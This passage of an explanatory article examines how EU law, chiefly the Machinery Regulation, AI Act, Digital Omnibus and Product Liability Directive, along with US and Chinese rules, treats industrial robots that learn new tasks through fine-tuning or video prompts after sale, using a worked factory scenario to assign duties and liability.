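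The five-year log covers safety software, not every version of an ordinary policy, but a separate rule requires the machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software or configuration. New weights are clearly a software modification. A demonstration placed in the robot's input might count as configuration or simply as data. Without a record of the demonstration, investigators may be unable to reconstruct why the robot moved as it did.

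### When a later change counts as substantial

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it. They must assess the risks, carry out the right conformity procedure and declare that the affected machine complies. Under Article 3, a change to a machine already sold or in use is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
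2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to alter the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A substantial modification can be digital, so new weights can qualify. But the third condition fits mechanical hazards better than learned behaviour. If fine-tuning made a robot hand over knives blade first, as the robot in *Behavior Uncloning* sometimes did, the update would increase a risk. It might still not count as a substantial modification, because the remedy may be more training rather than a new guard.

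Even then, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 17 also sets a stricter test for importers and distributors, who legally become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, whether or not it needs a new guard. An integrator, a company that builds robots into working installations, could fall under this rule if it also distributes the robot.

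### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with continued learning more explicitly. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A fleet that trains on its own successful runs has such a loop. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment. A provider might, for example, list which skills it will retrain, within what limits and with which tests.

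Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply. The European Commission must now add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the main law empowers it to adopt.

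These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, the new date for high-risk AI in regulated products. High-risk systems on the AI Act's separate list of sensitive uses must comply from 2 December 2027. That list includes software that evaluates workers, so the earlier date could apply to an employer that uses robot training videos to evaluate the workers in them.

The Machinery Regulation's rules on learning machines apply from January 2027, but manufacturers may have to wait until August 2028 for the fuller requirements on data, human oversight and incident reporting. The provisions that the Commission must reflect include Article 15 of the AI Act but not Article 43, which exempts planned changes. The Machinery Regulation also excludes planned changes from its definition of substantial modification, but it doesn't say by what point the manufacturer must have planned them.

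The Digital Omnibus also tries to clarify which AI systems are safety components. The term covers systems whose failure would endanger people, but not those used only for purposes such as automation or convenience, without a safety aspect. A robot's policy automates work, but its failure could also make the arm hit someone. If a separate safety function reliably stops the arm, there is a stronger case that the policy falls outside the definition. Even a safety component is high-risk under this route only if the product requires an outside assessment.

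In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP takes the view that lawmakers intended to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. A manufacturer designing a robot now knows which subjects those acts must cover but not the exact requirements.

### A new task on Tuesday

Suppose an integrator sells a factory a robot cell in March 2027. The robot packs plastic covers, and a certified scanner stops it when someone comes near. Later, a worker records a video of packing steel housings, and the robot starts the new task the same day.

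The integrator is normally the cell's legal manufacturer. An arm sold without a specific application is usually partly completed machinery, and the company that turns it into a working cell takes on the main duties. A factory that builds a cell for its own use has the same duties. General-purpose robots are harder to classify, because the Machinery Regulation also treats a machine as complete if it lacks only the software for an application that its manufacturer foresaw. The maker of a humanoid that can learn many jobs may therefore be responsible for the complete machine, provided the maker foresaw the job.

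The integrator should have considered Tuesday's change before the sale. Under Recital 32, the risk assessment should address foreseen software updates and the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. If the cell's instructions allow new packing tasks with parts of up to 5 kg, the assessment should already cover a 3 kg housing, and the integrator doesn't have to repeat the assessment for each video.

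The employer has to reassess the risk however the robot learned the task. EU workplace law, mainly Directives 89/391 and 2009/104, requires employers to evaluate risks, adapt their protective measures to changing circumstances and provide equipment that suits the work. National laws make these duties binding. Steel housings, for example, can have sharp edges and cause worse injuries if they fall. They can also lengthen the arm's braking distance, so the scanner's stop zone may be too small. The employer will often need the integrator's data to check this.

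| What the employer finds on Tuesday | What follows |
|---|---|
| The new task is within the limits the integrator planned for | The employer updates its workplace assessment. The cell needs no new conformity assessment |
| The task is outside those limits, but the existing protection is sufficient | The employer should consult the integrator. The change is probably not substantial |
| The task is unplanned and needs a new light curtain, which requires changes to the safety control system | Whoever carries out the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the affected machine again |

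In the last case, the manufacturer would be the employer if its own staff made the change, or the integrator if the employer hired it to make the change. The worker who recorded the video on the employer's behalf wouldn't become the manufacturer. The integrator might still have broken the law at the time of sale, because the control system was supposed to keep the robot within its defined task.

These answers mostly stay the same if only the prompt changed, because whether a modification is substantial depends on its effect on safety. A steel housing is just as heavy whether the robot learned to lift it from a prompt or through fine-tuning. But if the integrator sold the robot to be taught with video prompts, it has a stronger argument that a new video is ordinary use, like loading another program.

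The scope of the reassessment depends on how the robot learned the new task. After fine-tuning, the employer can't assume that the robot still packs plastic covers as it did on Monday, so the old tasks need checking too. If the robot learned from a video with its weights fixed, removing the video restores the earlier input, provided the robot hasn't stored anything else from the new task. The checks can then focus on the steel housings and on how the robot switches between tasks.

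The robot's maker could also upload new weights to the whole fleet, and would then be responsible for the modification. It might argue that the update can't be "unplanned" because it planned the change before sending it. Recital 32 refers to updates foreseen when the machine was first sold or used, which suggests that the planning must happen by then, but the binding definition contains no date.

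Some home robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, because it excludes household appliances that are covered by the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws. Nobody has settled whether a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance. If the exclusion applies, the General Product Safety Regulation can fill gaps in the other rules. It lists a product's learning functions among the things to consider when judging safety. If the Machinery Regulation does apply, owners who modify a robot for their own private use don't take on a manufacturer's duties.

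### Who pays if the robot injures someone?

The rules described above aim to prevent injuries, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products sold or put into service after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones.

An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Article 7 requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

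Suppose the robot drops a steel housing on a worker's foot on Thursday. The manufacturer could normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the robot. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect came from software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. The overnight upload clearly fits that description. The worker's video is a less clear case, because the employer supplied it but the manufacturer designed the robot to learn from such videos. If the employer substantially modified the robot outside the manufacturer's control, the employer can also be liable as a manufacturer.

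Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The robot's safety logs would be especially useful evidence, but the Machinery Regulation requires them "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance to authorities, so it is uncertain whether an injured worker's lawyer could obtain them.

### Robot standards and the missing guidance

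Laws set the goals, and standards give engineers methods for reaching them. In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its integration into a working cell, including separation distances. The standard is voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by contract.

Under EU law, once the European Commission lists a standard in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its machine meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), reviewers were checking around 670 existing standards against the Machinery Regulation in April. The Commission planned to add restrictions where standards didn't meet new requirements, such as those on AI.

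In many position papers, industry asked the Commission to delay the rules on protecting software and control systems from corruption, so that they would align with the EU's separate cybersecurity law. The Commission replied that it foresaw no delay. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" in case the standards were late.

The official guide is also incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on protection against corruption. The editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions, where manufacturers might expect an explanation of "self-evolving". The guide won't be legally binding, so a court could reject its interpretation.

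Safety experts also disagree about physical guards. France told the expert group that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks, conflicts with the Machinery Regulation's guarding requirements. The draft would allow alternatives where fixed or interlocked guards aren't practical. Some participants argued that guards shouldn't be the only solution, while others wanted to protect the law's safety aims. The group agreed that the draft needed improvement.

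Humanoids that have to balance actively need additional rules for stopping. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots of this kind, with legs or wheels. Until it is finished, manufacturers have to decide for themselves what counts as a safe stop. Even the final standard will be voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### Rules in the United States and China

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's conformity assessment for industrial robots, and OSHA has no binding standard specifically for robots. OSHA applies general rules on machine guarding and on isolating machines from their energy supply during maintenance. Employers must also keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury.

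The national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is based on ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but in an enforcement case OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was recognised. After Tuesday's video, the immediate duty to protect workers would fall on the American employer, even if the robot's maker had said nothing about new tasks.

China's mandatory national standards carry the prefix GB, and its recommended ones carry GB/T. It issued its versions of earlier editions of ISO 10218 as mandatory standards, under the number GB 11291. These standards predate robots that learn from video. The industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoids in late 2025, but recommended standards don't bind manufacturers by themselves.

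China's Work Safety Law also requires employers that introduce new technology or equipment to understand its safety characteristics, take effective protective measures and train their workers. A factory manager could explain a conventional robot's speed and reach from its manual. If the robot had recently learned a new task, the manager would also need to know what that task had changed.
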